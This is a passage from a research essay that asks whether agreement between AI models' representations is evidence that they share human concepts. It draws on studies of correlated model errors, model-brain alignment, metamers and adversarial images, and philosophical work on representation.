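The biologist Richard Levins faced a similar problem with mathematical models of animal populations, all of which contained false simplifications. In 1966 he proposed trusting the results shared by models with different simplifications, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes this as one case of a general method called *robustness analysis*, in which a scientist reaches a result in several independent ways, looks for what stays the same, works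 out what the agreement depends on and explains any failures to agree. If each of m ways is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, all of them are wrong with probability pᵐ, which is the 0.1⁵ in the example of the five models.

Wimsatt also gave an example of illusory robustness. Biologists had built models of group selection, which is evolution driven by differences between whole groups instead of individuals. Almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter, although some of their builders were sympathetic to the idea. Michael Wade then found in experiments with flour beetles that group selection could overpower individual selection. In twelve of the models, he identified five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Every model included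 at least three of the five assumptions, and five models included all of them.

*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) describes Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober's 1993 criticism of Levins's method. Scientists may know that at least one of their models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. A shared conclusion is guaranteed to be true only if at least one model is true, but scientists mostly use the method when they know that all their models are simplifications. Levins replied that the method also relies on observation, which biologists use to choose what the models have in common and to test the models' predictions.

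Weisberg argues that robustness analysis supports a conditional claim. Many models of predators and prey predict that a pesticide that kills both will leave more prey relative to predators. They support the claim that this happens wherever predators and prey limit each other in a certain way, other things being equal. Only observation can show whether the animals in a particular lake limit each other in that way. For AI models, the corresponding claim is that any network trained well on records of a certain kind will contain a certain variable. Agreement between models can strongly support that claim without showing that the variable is what people mean by a word.

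*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) contrasts theoretical models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different makers all read 300 pounds, the person on them almost certainly weighs 300 pounds, since the weight causes the readings and the scales are unlikely to share a fault. A theoretical model's conclusion isn't caused by the fact it describes, so Harris argues that agreement between such models doesn't support their conclusion in the same way. A trained network is causally linked to the world through its training data, but for language models that data is mostly what people wrote, so five of them may share an error, as five people reading the same faulty scale would.

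Complete independence is probably too much to require. Schupbach points out in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that even successful cases in science lack it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water and suspected the movement was peculiar to that plant. Pollen from other plants moved too, which ruled this out. So did powdered minerals, including a piece of the Sphinx, which ruled out any explanation based on life. The experiments shared most of their equipment and conditions, and many faults could therefore have affected all of them. On Schupbach's account, they were valuable because each ruled out a rival explanation the earlier ones had left open.

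By this standard, agreement between two training runs of the same model rules out an accident of the first run. Agreement with a model trained on other people's writing rules out a misconception peculiar to the first group of writers. If five models of the same kind already agree, agreement from a sixth rules out very little more.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure how often models give the same wrong answers to questions with known answers, but they lack the ground truth needed to measure how often models share a wrong concept mapping. Shared wrong answers are only indirect evidence about the models' representations. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. But models that make similar mistakes may not have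 similar mechanisms, since Nielsen and colleagues proved that almost identical outputs can come from very different representations.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for a shared developer or architecture.

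Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right 81 per cent of the time by chance. They then had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after the researchers corrected for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a more accurate Llama model to be right 67 per cent of the time.

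Shared mistakes make a panel of models less informative than its size suggests. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent models. As k grows, this approaches 1/r. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that had to pick the better of two responses.

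| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five smaller open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five smaller open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

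With a correlation of 0.39, no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applied a different formula to 17 models that take both images and text, and found they were worth fewer than three independent ones.

These figures measure how much averaging reduces a panel's errors, so we can't use them as the number of factors of 9 in Bayes' rule. Kohli's results for unanimous verdicts are closer to what we need for Bayes' rule. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, so the odds that a unanimous answer was right were 10 to 1. If the models had been independent, the odds would have been about 5,000 to 1.

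Some of the shared errors could come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key. In Kohli's test, pairs that people found ambiguous explained only about 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. The panel was also worth only two independent judges on a test with definite right answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors when small models estimated quantities. An audit flagged possible answer-key mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the items, but removing those items changed the shared error very little.

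Some wrong answers are much more tempting than others, so false answers can match more often than Lewis assumed in the argument about witnesses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

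Voting works better when models that are wrong give different wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can identify correct reasoning better than a model trained to grade each step. Its analysis still includes a *shared-error floor*, the probability that all the models agree on one wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect. The 0.2 in the five-model example corresponds to this floor. Concept mapping is probably more like the law questions than like problems where wrong answers differ, because every model could choose the same plausible rival, such as "looks convincing".

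### Choosing a mapping because models agree on it

The calculation so far concerned a single mapping that a researcher had proposed before checking for agreement, but researchers often search many candidates. Suppose a list of 1,000 directions contains one right one, and all five models support a particular direction on the list. If the models are independent, the probability that this direction is right is about 98 per cent. If each wrong direction has a 0.2 chance of being supported by all five models because of a shared bias, about 200 wrong directions will pass the test, and the probability falls to about 1 in 340.

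Agreement is even weaker evidence when a search reports only the best direction it finds. Even if none of the 1,000 directions were right, the models would all agree on about 200 of them. Finding one such direction therefore doesn't show that the concept is in the models at all.

Testing the winner on new models guards against a win by luck, much as a permutation test corrects for a search over layers, but not against a bias that the new models share with the old ones. When the method itself produces agreement, as training a single sparse autoencoder on several models does, the factor in Bayes' rule is close to 1, so the agreement is little evidence.

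Selecting by agreement can also favour the wrong candidate. In the vault example, every good predictor represents *c*, but some predictors may track the diamond's location poorly or in a form that is hard to match across models. A researcher who kept the most widely shared direction would then choose *c* instead of the diamond's location.

### What disagreement shows

Disagreement is also evidence. In the example with the shared bias, suppose four of the five models support the mapping and one doesn't. The bias would have affected all five, so the exception rules it out, and the odds rise by a factor of about 900 instead of 3. This happens only because the example assumes that a bias affects every model or none. Real biases often affect only some models. In Kohli's test, the majority answer was right 90.9 per cent of the time when the models were unanimous and 63.1 per cent when they weren't,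 although the second figure includes close votes as well as single exceptions. Agreement was thus useful for ranking answers by reliability, even though it greatly overstated how reliable they were.

Disagreement between models can also come from the tool used to compare them. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model differed in most of their features, so failing to find a match between different models may be weak evidence that the models differ. Suppose a tool finds a matching feature 30 per cent of the time when the models share the concept and 1 per cent of the time when they don't. Finding a match multiplies the odds that they share it by 30, while finding none multiplies the odds by about 0.7, which lowers a 50 per cent probability only to 41 per cent.

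Wimsatt recommends using such failures to recalibrate the instrument. For concept mappings, a researcher could first run the tool several times on one model and measure how often its results disagree. Disagreement between methods can also expose an error. Schupbach gives the example of the mesosome, a bag-like structure that biologists saw in early electron microscope pictures of bacteria. It appeared only with some ways of preparing the sample, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created it.

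### Which differences make models more independent

Changing the random seed or the prompt does little to make model judges more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added a second copy of a judge trained from a different seed, the panel gained the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges. Using two styles of prompt did not measurably change how strongly errors correlated on their main test.

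Choosing models from different companies only partly reduces the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. The difference was larger in *Hidden Clones*, at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, but 0.53 is still high. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's.

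Using a different architecture adds little independence if the data stay the same. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trained several kinds of model to predict house prices from one dataset and found that their errors were highly correlated. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that errors became less correlated as training methods diverged. The least correlated models tended to differ in both their dataset and their training framework, which includes the objective.

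Combining strong and weak models had the largest effect in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. The average correlation between a leading model's errors and a smaller open model's was only 0.07, compared with 0.42 between leading models from different companies. But a weak model that backs right and wrong mappings equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however independent it is. In one of the two tests, the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for the larger mixed panel.

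None of these studies compared models trained on different modalities, such as images and text. Schupbach's account suggests that such models should be especially useful, because a model trained only on images can't have learned misleading habits of wording from text. Overall, the evidence favours changing the source of the data first, ideally to another modality or instrument, then the training objective, and only then the architecture. However, models this different have so far agreed mainly on broad groupings.

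Researchers can also measure how different two models are instead of relying on labels. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together rather than separately. A large saving means that the answers share many patterns. After a correction for character frequency, pairs that shared fewer patterns also shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after accounting for ability and similarity of meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared mistakes averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth, so even the least similar pairs tended to fail together more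 often than chance would predict.

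## Whether people share the representations that models share

The fourth premise of the argument from agreement is that people's concepts have the same structure as the models' concepts. Testing this requires comparing people with models, but researchers can't read off a person's representation of a picture as a list of numbers. They have to infer it from the person's choices or brain activity.

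### Comparing a person with a model

In the *odd-one-out* task, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two, without being told what kind of similarity to use. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes the THINGS dataset, which has 4.70 million of these triplets, judged by 12,340 people and covering 1,854 objects.

A researcher can find a model's odd one out among three pictures by pairing the two whose representations are most similar and taking the third. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) defines odd-one-out accuracy as the share of triplets in which the model's choice matches the human one. Suppose a model gives a lizard and a fern a similarity of 0.7, the lizard and a dog 0.5, and the dog and the fern 0.2. The model's odd one out is the dog, but most people would probably pick the fern,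 because the other two are animals.

Guessing gives an accuracy of 33 per cent. Because people often disagree with each other, even a perfect model of their choices could reach only about 67 per cent on THINGS, a limit called the *noise ceiling*.

Researchers also ask people to rate how similar two pictures are, or to arrange many pictures so that similar ones are close together. They then correlate the ratings or distances with the model's.

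Researchers usually compare AI models with brain activity by using an *encoding model*. People look at pictures or listen to stories while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. The researcher gives the same material to an AI model and finds the weighted sum of the entries in the model's representation that best predicts each block's response. These predictions are then scored by their accuracy on new material, often as a share of a noise ceiling, which is an estimate of the highest accuracy possible given the variation in the brain's responses. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews 25 fMRI studies, 22 of which used encoding models. The main alternative, *representational similarity analysis*, compares a table of distances between the brain's responses to different items with the same table for the model, much as CKA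 compares two models.

### Dimensions that networks and brains share

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, tested whether the parts of a representation that networks share are also shared by human brains. They split each network's activity into *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. They scored each component on universality, which is how well other networks' activity predicted it, and on brain similarity, which is how well human fMRI responses predicted it. The fMRI data came from eight people who had all seen the same 872 photographs.

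The networks in one set differed only in their random starting weights, those in a second set differed in architecture, and those in a third differed in training task. The three sets together had almost 230,000 dimensions. In each set, most dimensions scored near zero on both universality and similarity to the brain, while a small minority scored high on both. Hardly any dimensions were similar to the brain without being universal.

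Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but these were much less similar to the brain and mostly tracked broad gradients of light and dark. The match with the brain therefore depends on learning. In trained networks, the 100 most universal dimensions of a late layer grouped photographs by subject, such as food, sports and animals. Distances between photographs in a map of these dimensions correlated at 0.35 with distances between the meanings of their captions, compared with zero for the 100 least universal dimensions.

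*Universal dimensions of visual representation*, which a LessWrong post of the same title called some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis, supports the fourth premise for only a small part of each network. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five most universal dimensions, the average score for representational similarity to the brain rose slightly. A score that doesn't fall when nearly everything else in the network is removed can't show whether the brain shares the network's finer distinctions. Easily learned features may dominate such scores anyway.

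*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* used a different method to split up representations and reached a similar result. It described each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions, based on how similarly the model represented 22,248 pictures of objects. People then judged what the highest-scoring pictures for a sample of the dimensions had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones.

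Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting human odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76) and the activity of neurons in monkeys (0.74). The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. The more universal half of a model's dimensions matched 42 per cent of human choices, compared with 37 per cent for the other half. Both figures are closer to the 33 per cent expected from guessing than to the noise ceiling, though reducing a model to 25 dimensions discards much of its information. The less universal dimensions accounted for as much of each model's similarity structure as the universal ones did.

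People built or selected these 162 models for tasks that people care about, and the test pictures showed everyday objects. These choices could explain some of the models' agreement with people. The researchers also tested nine models that others had retrained on human similarity judgements. Eight had become more universal, so making models more like people can also make them more like one another.

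Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, compared whole models, using the vision model that classified images best as a reference. The more closely other models resembled the reference, the better they predicted human fMRI responses. In one high-level visual area that responds to bodies, the median model reached about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling. Models that resembled the reference also classified images better, so skill at classification could explain both their agreement with it and their match with the brain. That explanation fits the 162-model study less well, because universality in that study had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy.

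Models that perform better may not always match the brain more closely. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reports that the match worsened as performance improved, based on recordings that map which parts of an image drive neurons in two monkeys.

The evidence for language models is also mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes several studies in which larger models predicted brain activity better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Larger models tend to have longer representations, which give an encoding model more numbers to predict from, even if the language model has learned nothing. In another study, models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well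 as models trained on billions.

### Predicting in both directions

An encoding model can predict brain activity well even if the network represents many things that the brain does not. Suppose a brain area represents two variables, and a network represents the same two along with eight unrelated ones. The network predicts the brain area perfectly, because the encoding model does not have to use the other eight. The brain area, however, predicts only two of the network's ten variables.

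In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Muzellec and Kar found that networks predicted neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex much better than the neurons predicted the networks' units. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well both ways, which suggests that the imbalance reflects a real difference between networks and brains. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar found that the network units that neurons predicted best were also better at predicting how well people and monkeys told objects apart.

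In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to reduce the imbalance by training a vision network with an extra penalty that concentrated its activity in fewer directions. They compared the network with recordings from 168 sites in monkey inferior temporal cortex. The share of the units' variation that the neurons could predict rose from 12 to 29 per cent, but the network predicted the neurons less well. Activity that varies in fewer directions may simply be easier to predict, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned more monkey-like concepts. Some of the unexplained variation may correspond to neurons that nobody recorded.

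Two proposals would make the comparison stricter. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends comparing a model with a brain in both directions, as one would compare two brains. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model's activity should differ from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's.

Successful prediction also doesn't show that a network contains a counterpart to any particular part of the brain. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* found that network units that respond mainly to one category, such as faces, lacked the stable response patterns of the human brain regions that specialise in the same category. A weighted sum of a network's units can still predict those regions' responses, because the regression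 can combine any of the available units to fit them. A researcher who wants to label a particular unit or direction needs stronger evidence than accurate predictions of brain responses.

### Where models misjudge similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, looked for the kinds of similarity on which vision models and people differ. They collected odd-one-out choices for three kinds of picture triplet: coarse, where the pictures come from broadly different categories; fine, where all three come from one category; and boundary, where two share a category and the third does not.

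The table shows how often the models made the same choice as most people, before and after retraining. The last column shows how consistently people agreed with one another.

| Kind of triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

Models were good at finding the picture from a different category, but much worse at judging how the categories relate. On coarse triplets, the weakest model did little better than guessing. One standard model placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds, whereas people would group them with other animals. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly outperformed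 them.

This is a problem for the agreement proposal because very different models agree mainly on broad groupings. Two models can agree on how categories relate to each other while both differ from people. But the models did not share all of their differences from people. Before retraining, models with different training objectives had quite dissimilar representations, so comparing them would have exposed some of these differences.

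Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a large vision model to predict the human choices in THINGS. They then used it to predict choices for new triplets from ImageNet, and trained other models to reproduce those predictions. The retrained models became more like one another and more like people. They also got better at classifying pictures from a single example per category in 32 of 40 tests.

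Human judgements were therefore enough to correct much of the mismatch, but they are a form of ground truth and are available only for things people can judge.

Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, narrowed the gap without training on human choices. They trained a model to pick up thousands of new tasks from a few examples each, such as recognising small animals or things made of fabric. Learning these tasks changed the representations of four existing vision models, which then predicted human odd-one-out choices better. A model trained on the same tasks without having to learn each one afresh usually improved less. This suggests that the need for flexibility helps shape human representations. The tasks still reflected some human influence, because they came from a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, which learned from captions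 people wrote.

### Images that a network can't tell apart

People and networks can agree on ordinary pictures but differ on which changes to a picture matter. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with *model metamers*, inputs that produce almost the same activity in a network as a natural image or sound. To make one, they started with random noise and adjusted it until the activity at a chosen layer matched the activity for, say, a photograph of a dog. All later layers then matched too, so the network classified the result as a dog.

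If the network ignored only differences that people also ignore when recognising things, people would recognise the metamer as a dog. Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories. People usually recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers, where many of the images looked like noise. The result held for ten networks trained with labels and was similar for four trained without them. Metamers of networks trained to recognise spoken words also sounded like noise.

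Predicting brain activity well did not ensure that people could recognise a network's metamers. Of the first five vision networks that Feather and colleagues tested, four ranked among the top 11 on a standard benchmark for predicting brain activity. Across 26 vision networks, benchmark scores had no statistically significant correlation with how well people recognised the metamers.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers. Across 219 layers from different vision networks, the metamers that people recognised best were also the ones other networks recognised best. Many of the differences between networks and people are therefore specific to a single network.

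This supports using agreement as a filter, because a researcher who keeps only what several networks share should remove many non-human quirks without needing human judgements. *Adversarial training*, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to fool it, made metamers easier to recognise for both people and other networks. Feather and colleagues take this to mean that the training removes quirks without adding new ones.

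Agreement between networks is a weaker filter when the networks share a component. Metamers from one standard speech network were more recognisable to other speech networks than metamers from a comparable vision network were to other vision networks. Feather and colleagues suggest this may be because all the speech networks began with the same simulation of the inner ear. Passing the metamer test proves little by itself, since a system that merely copied its input would pass.

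### Changes that people can't see

Adversarial images show that networks can differ from people in the same way as each other. Changes to a photograph of an apple that are too small for people to notice can make a network confidently classify it as a toaster. Changes designed to fool one network often fool others that were trained separately. When several networks make the same mistake on such an image, they are responding to a feature that people don't use, and their agreement would count as evidence that the feature is a real concept.

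A simplified network shows how invisible changes can have a large effect and carry over to other networks. Suppose its score for "toaster" is a weighted sum of about 150,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.0001 to the score, so together they add 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.04.

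Suppose a second network's weights have the same sign as the first network's for 60 per cent of the pixels. The same changes raise its score at those pixels and lower it at the other 40 per cent, for a net increase of 3. That is a fifth of the effect on the first network, but still about 75 times the effect of random changes. Two networks can therefore be vulnerable to the same image even if the signs of their weights match only slightly more often than chance.

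In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to make networks respond to changes in pictures more as people do. Their network receives several copies of each picture at different resolutions. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), the method shrinks each copy, adds noise, enlarges it and adds more noise. The method then combines classifications from several of the network's layers. A pattern of tiny changes that fools the network at full resolution may disappear in the lower-resolution copies.

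*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* emphasises what successful attacks on these networks looked like. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the cloud's white areas as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. People can see why such changes make a picture more like a mountain or a dinosaur. The essay concludes that networks can learn human-like versions of these concepts from internet images, but only if their design forces them to treat a picture consistently at different scales.

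That conclusion depends on how strong the attacks were. The later evaluation used attacks designed specifically for this defence, and they overcame most of its protection. The earlier attacks show that some of the network's mistakes make sense to people, but they do not show that it is immune to invisible changes.

Feather and colleagues provide separate evidence that architecture matters. They modified a network so that it blurred its internal signals before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false patterns. People recognised metamers from its middle layers much better than those from another modified network that was equally resistant to adversarial changes. Recognition of metamers from the final layers improved little.

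If a small design change can make a network's concepts more human-like, networks without that change may agree only because they share the usual design.

### Horses, and cows at night

Suppose a part of a model becomes active whenever a picture shows a horse, and also when it shows a cow in the dark. That part could stand for "horse" and respond to cows at night by mistake, or it could stand for "horse or cow at night" and make no mistakes. Both descriptions fit every observation of when it is active. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the second description is a disjunction ("this or that"). *The Concept of Representation in ML* applies this problem to the Platonic representation hypothesis.

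Comparing models doesn't help if they all treat cows at night the same way. Five models might each have a part that is active for the same 990 pictures of horses and the same ten pictures of cows at night. They would agree perfectly whether that part represents horses and makes ten errors, or represents both horses and cows at night and makes none. Someone who knew which animals were in the dark pictures could identify the ten cows, but that knowledge is ground truth, and they would still need a reason to call those ten cases errors.

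Fodor's problem also arises for a concept that is never misapplied. A dog reflects light, which forms a pattern on the retina, which causes activity in the brain. That activity correlates with the dog, the light and the retinal pattern, so correlation alone can't show that it represents the dog rather than the light.

Some replies tie meaning to function. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argue that an internal state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it has this function because of how it helped the system or its ancestors succeed. If a state evolved to help an animal find horses, its response to a cow at night is an error. AI models have no evolutionary history, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning can also give a state a function if the state reliably contributes to success. *The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore recommends studying how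 the rest of the model uses a state, which a similarity score doesn't measure.

This reply may have an unwelcome result when applied to a trained model. If the people who labelled the training pictures also mistook night-time cows for horses, training rewarded the model for doing the same. The state's function would be to indicate "what people call a horse", and its responses to the cows would be correct. In the vault example, training on human judgements could likewise give a state the function of indicating that the footage looks convincing. A function-based account can explain what a model's variable means, but that meaning may not be the one the researcher was looking for.

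### "Good" and "honest"

The experiments on vision and hearing used everyday objects and words, which people largely agree on. People disagree much more about what counts as good or honest, so there may be no single human concept for a model to match. For example, a seller might truthfully say that a car passed its inspection last year but not mention that its brakes have since failed. The seller is honest if honesty means saying only what one believes, but not if it also means trying not to mislead.

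Models trained on what people write about such cases could represent both ideas, or blend them in proportion to how often writers use each. If separately trained models did this in the same way, their agreement would show that the pattern of usage is stable, but a researcher would still have to decide which idea to call "honest".

On coarse triplets, the retrained vision models matched the majority's choice more often than people agreed with one another. The majority's choice is a reasonable standard for which of three pictures looks out of place, but a more doubtful one for what is good, since most people in a society can be wrong about a moral question.

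*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes two views on whether models' idea of "good" matches ours. Some people take the behaviour of Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, as a sign that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness. If so, a capable model trained on human data should learn a concept close to ours and keep behaving well in new situations.

On the other view, only systems that learn under similar conditions share the concept. A model's idea of "good" could then agree with ours in almost every ordinary case, as an image classifier's idea of "apple" does, but differ in cases that someone could find by searching for them. Training a model hard to score well on its own idea of "good" could also lead to such cases. The essay leaves open which view is right.

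One reader of the essay argues that moral instincts evolved because humans are intelligent primates who live and cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. That would explain why human cultures share an idea of "good", and why an intelligent species with the social life of ants might not. Another reader replies that instincts and concepts are different, since people understand both selfishness and selflessness without being completely selfish or completely selfless. A model could likewise understand "good" without human instincts, but it might not act on that understanding.

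The reader who doubts that "good" is a natural abstraction accepts that it might be one for systems trying to predict people. Language models have to predict what people write, so they need to know what people would call good. This can differ from what is good when people are misinformed or biased.

Brain recordings have so far done little to show whether people share the representations that models share. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* describes a study by Meek and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on moral reasoning data or on people's brain activity. Neither kind of training consistently improved the models' match with the brain or their performance on moral tasks. The models came from early families such as BERT, and fMRI may be too coarse to detect the relevant differences, so the result is only weak evidence that the models' moral concepts differ from people's.

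A reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests a more direct test: training one learner on another's answers and checking whether the two generalise to new cases in the same way. Training a model on a person's answers could show whether they share a concept such as "horse", since people can check the new cases. For "good", the most informative cases would be the hard ones, where people disagree.

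## Tests of agreement where the correct answer is known

Researchers can test their methods on cases where they know the correct answer, which no one does for a mapping of the concept "good". They can hide a known network among several candidates, or train networks to rely on known cues, and then check whether a similarity score or consistency condition identifies the right network or cue. A method that fails such a test is unlikely to do better when the answer is unknown. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test cases are usually simpler than the cases where the methods are needed.

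### Hiding a known network among the candidates

Neuroscientists often rank AI models by how well they match brain recordings. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested whether the best match has the right design by replacing the brain with a network whose design they knew. They recorded 3,000 units from a layer of this network as it processed 3,200 pictures, then compared the recordings with six candidate networks. One candidate had the same design as the recorded network, but usually a different random starting point. The others had quite different designs, including one with feedback connections and one transformer.

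CKA gave the right design the highest score for every hidden network, but some wrong designs came close. Linear regression, the method behind encoding models, scored the wrong design higher in several layers. For one hidden network, it would have led a researcher to infer feedback connections that the network didn't have.

Conditions were favourable, since the recordings contained no noise and the right design was always among the candidates. Even so, realistic images separated the candidates better than images of textures or noise did.

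Han and colleagues then removed the exact design from the candidates and tested only whether the hidden network could be identified as a transformer or a convolutional network, an older design for images. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. For one hidden convolutional network, CKA showed no significant difference between the groups in seven layers. This version of the test is closer to concept mapping, where the right variable may not be among the candidates.

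Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test with noisy data. They took 20 vision models and fitted a linear map to each, so that its similarities best predicted people's odd-one-out choices. They then used each model's predictions in turn to simulate choices, with as much variability as real choices have, and refitted all 20 models to them. The test succeeded if the model that had generated the choices also predicted new simulated choices best.

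Guessing would identify the right model 5 per cent of the time. The success rate was below 20 per cent with a few thousand simulated choices, below 50 per cent with 100,000 (a typical size for a small experiment), and still below 80 per cent with 4.2 million. One version of CLIP repeatedly came out as the best match for data that other models had generated, so the errors were not random.

The fitted map caused much of the difficulty in identifying the right model. It moved every model's similarities towards those of people, which removed many of the differences between models. The hardest models to recover were those that the map changed most and those whose fitted representations varied in many directions. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. Restricting the map made the right model easier to identify, but the models then predicted real human choices much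 less accurately.

Much of the evidence for agreement, including brain predictions, stitching and the transfer of steering directions, depends on fitted maps. A good fit is easier to get with a more flexible map, so it is weaker evidence of which candidate is right.

Scores can also be misleadingly low. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the inputs have symmetries, functionally equivalent representations can have different tables of similarities.

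### Stitching networks that use different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested model stitching on networks they had trained to rely on different cues in pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. One network learned from pictures with random background colours, so only the digit's shape predicted the label. Another learned from pictures in which only the colour predicted the label. Both did well on pictures in which each digit had its own background colour.

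The researchers then fed the colour network's early layers into the shape network's later layers, using pictures in which colour was correlated with the digit. At all five joining points, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone. By the usual standard, the two networks were compatible, although one relied on colour and the other on shape.

The colour network might have passed on the digit's shape without using it, which would make the result less surprising. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network on pictures of solid colour with no digit and joined it to one trained on grey digits. They also tried more distant pairs, and replaced the first network with random vectors grouped around one centre per class. The table shows accuracy at the best joining point.

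| Source of the representation | Receiving network | Combined accuracy | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on solid colours | Grey digits | 100% | 99.0% |
| Network trained on photographs, limited to ten classes | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered random vectors | Photographs | 100% | 76.1% |
| Network trained on photographs with altered texture | Photographs | 49.2% | 76.1% |

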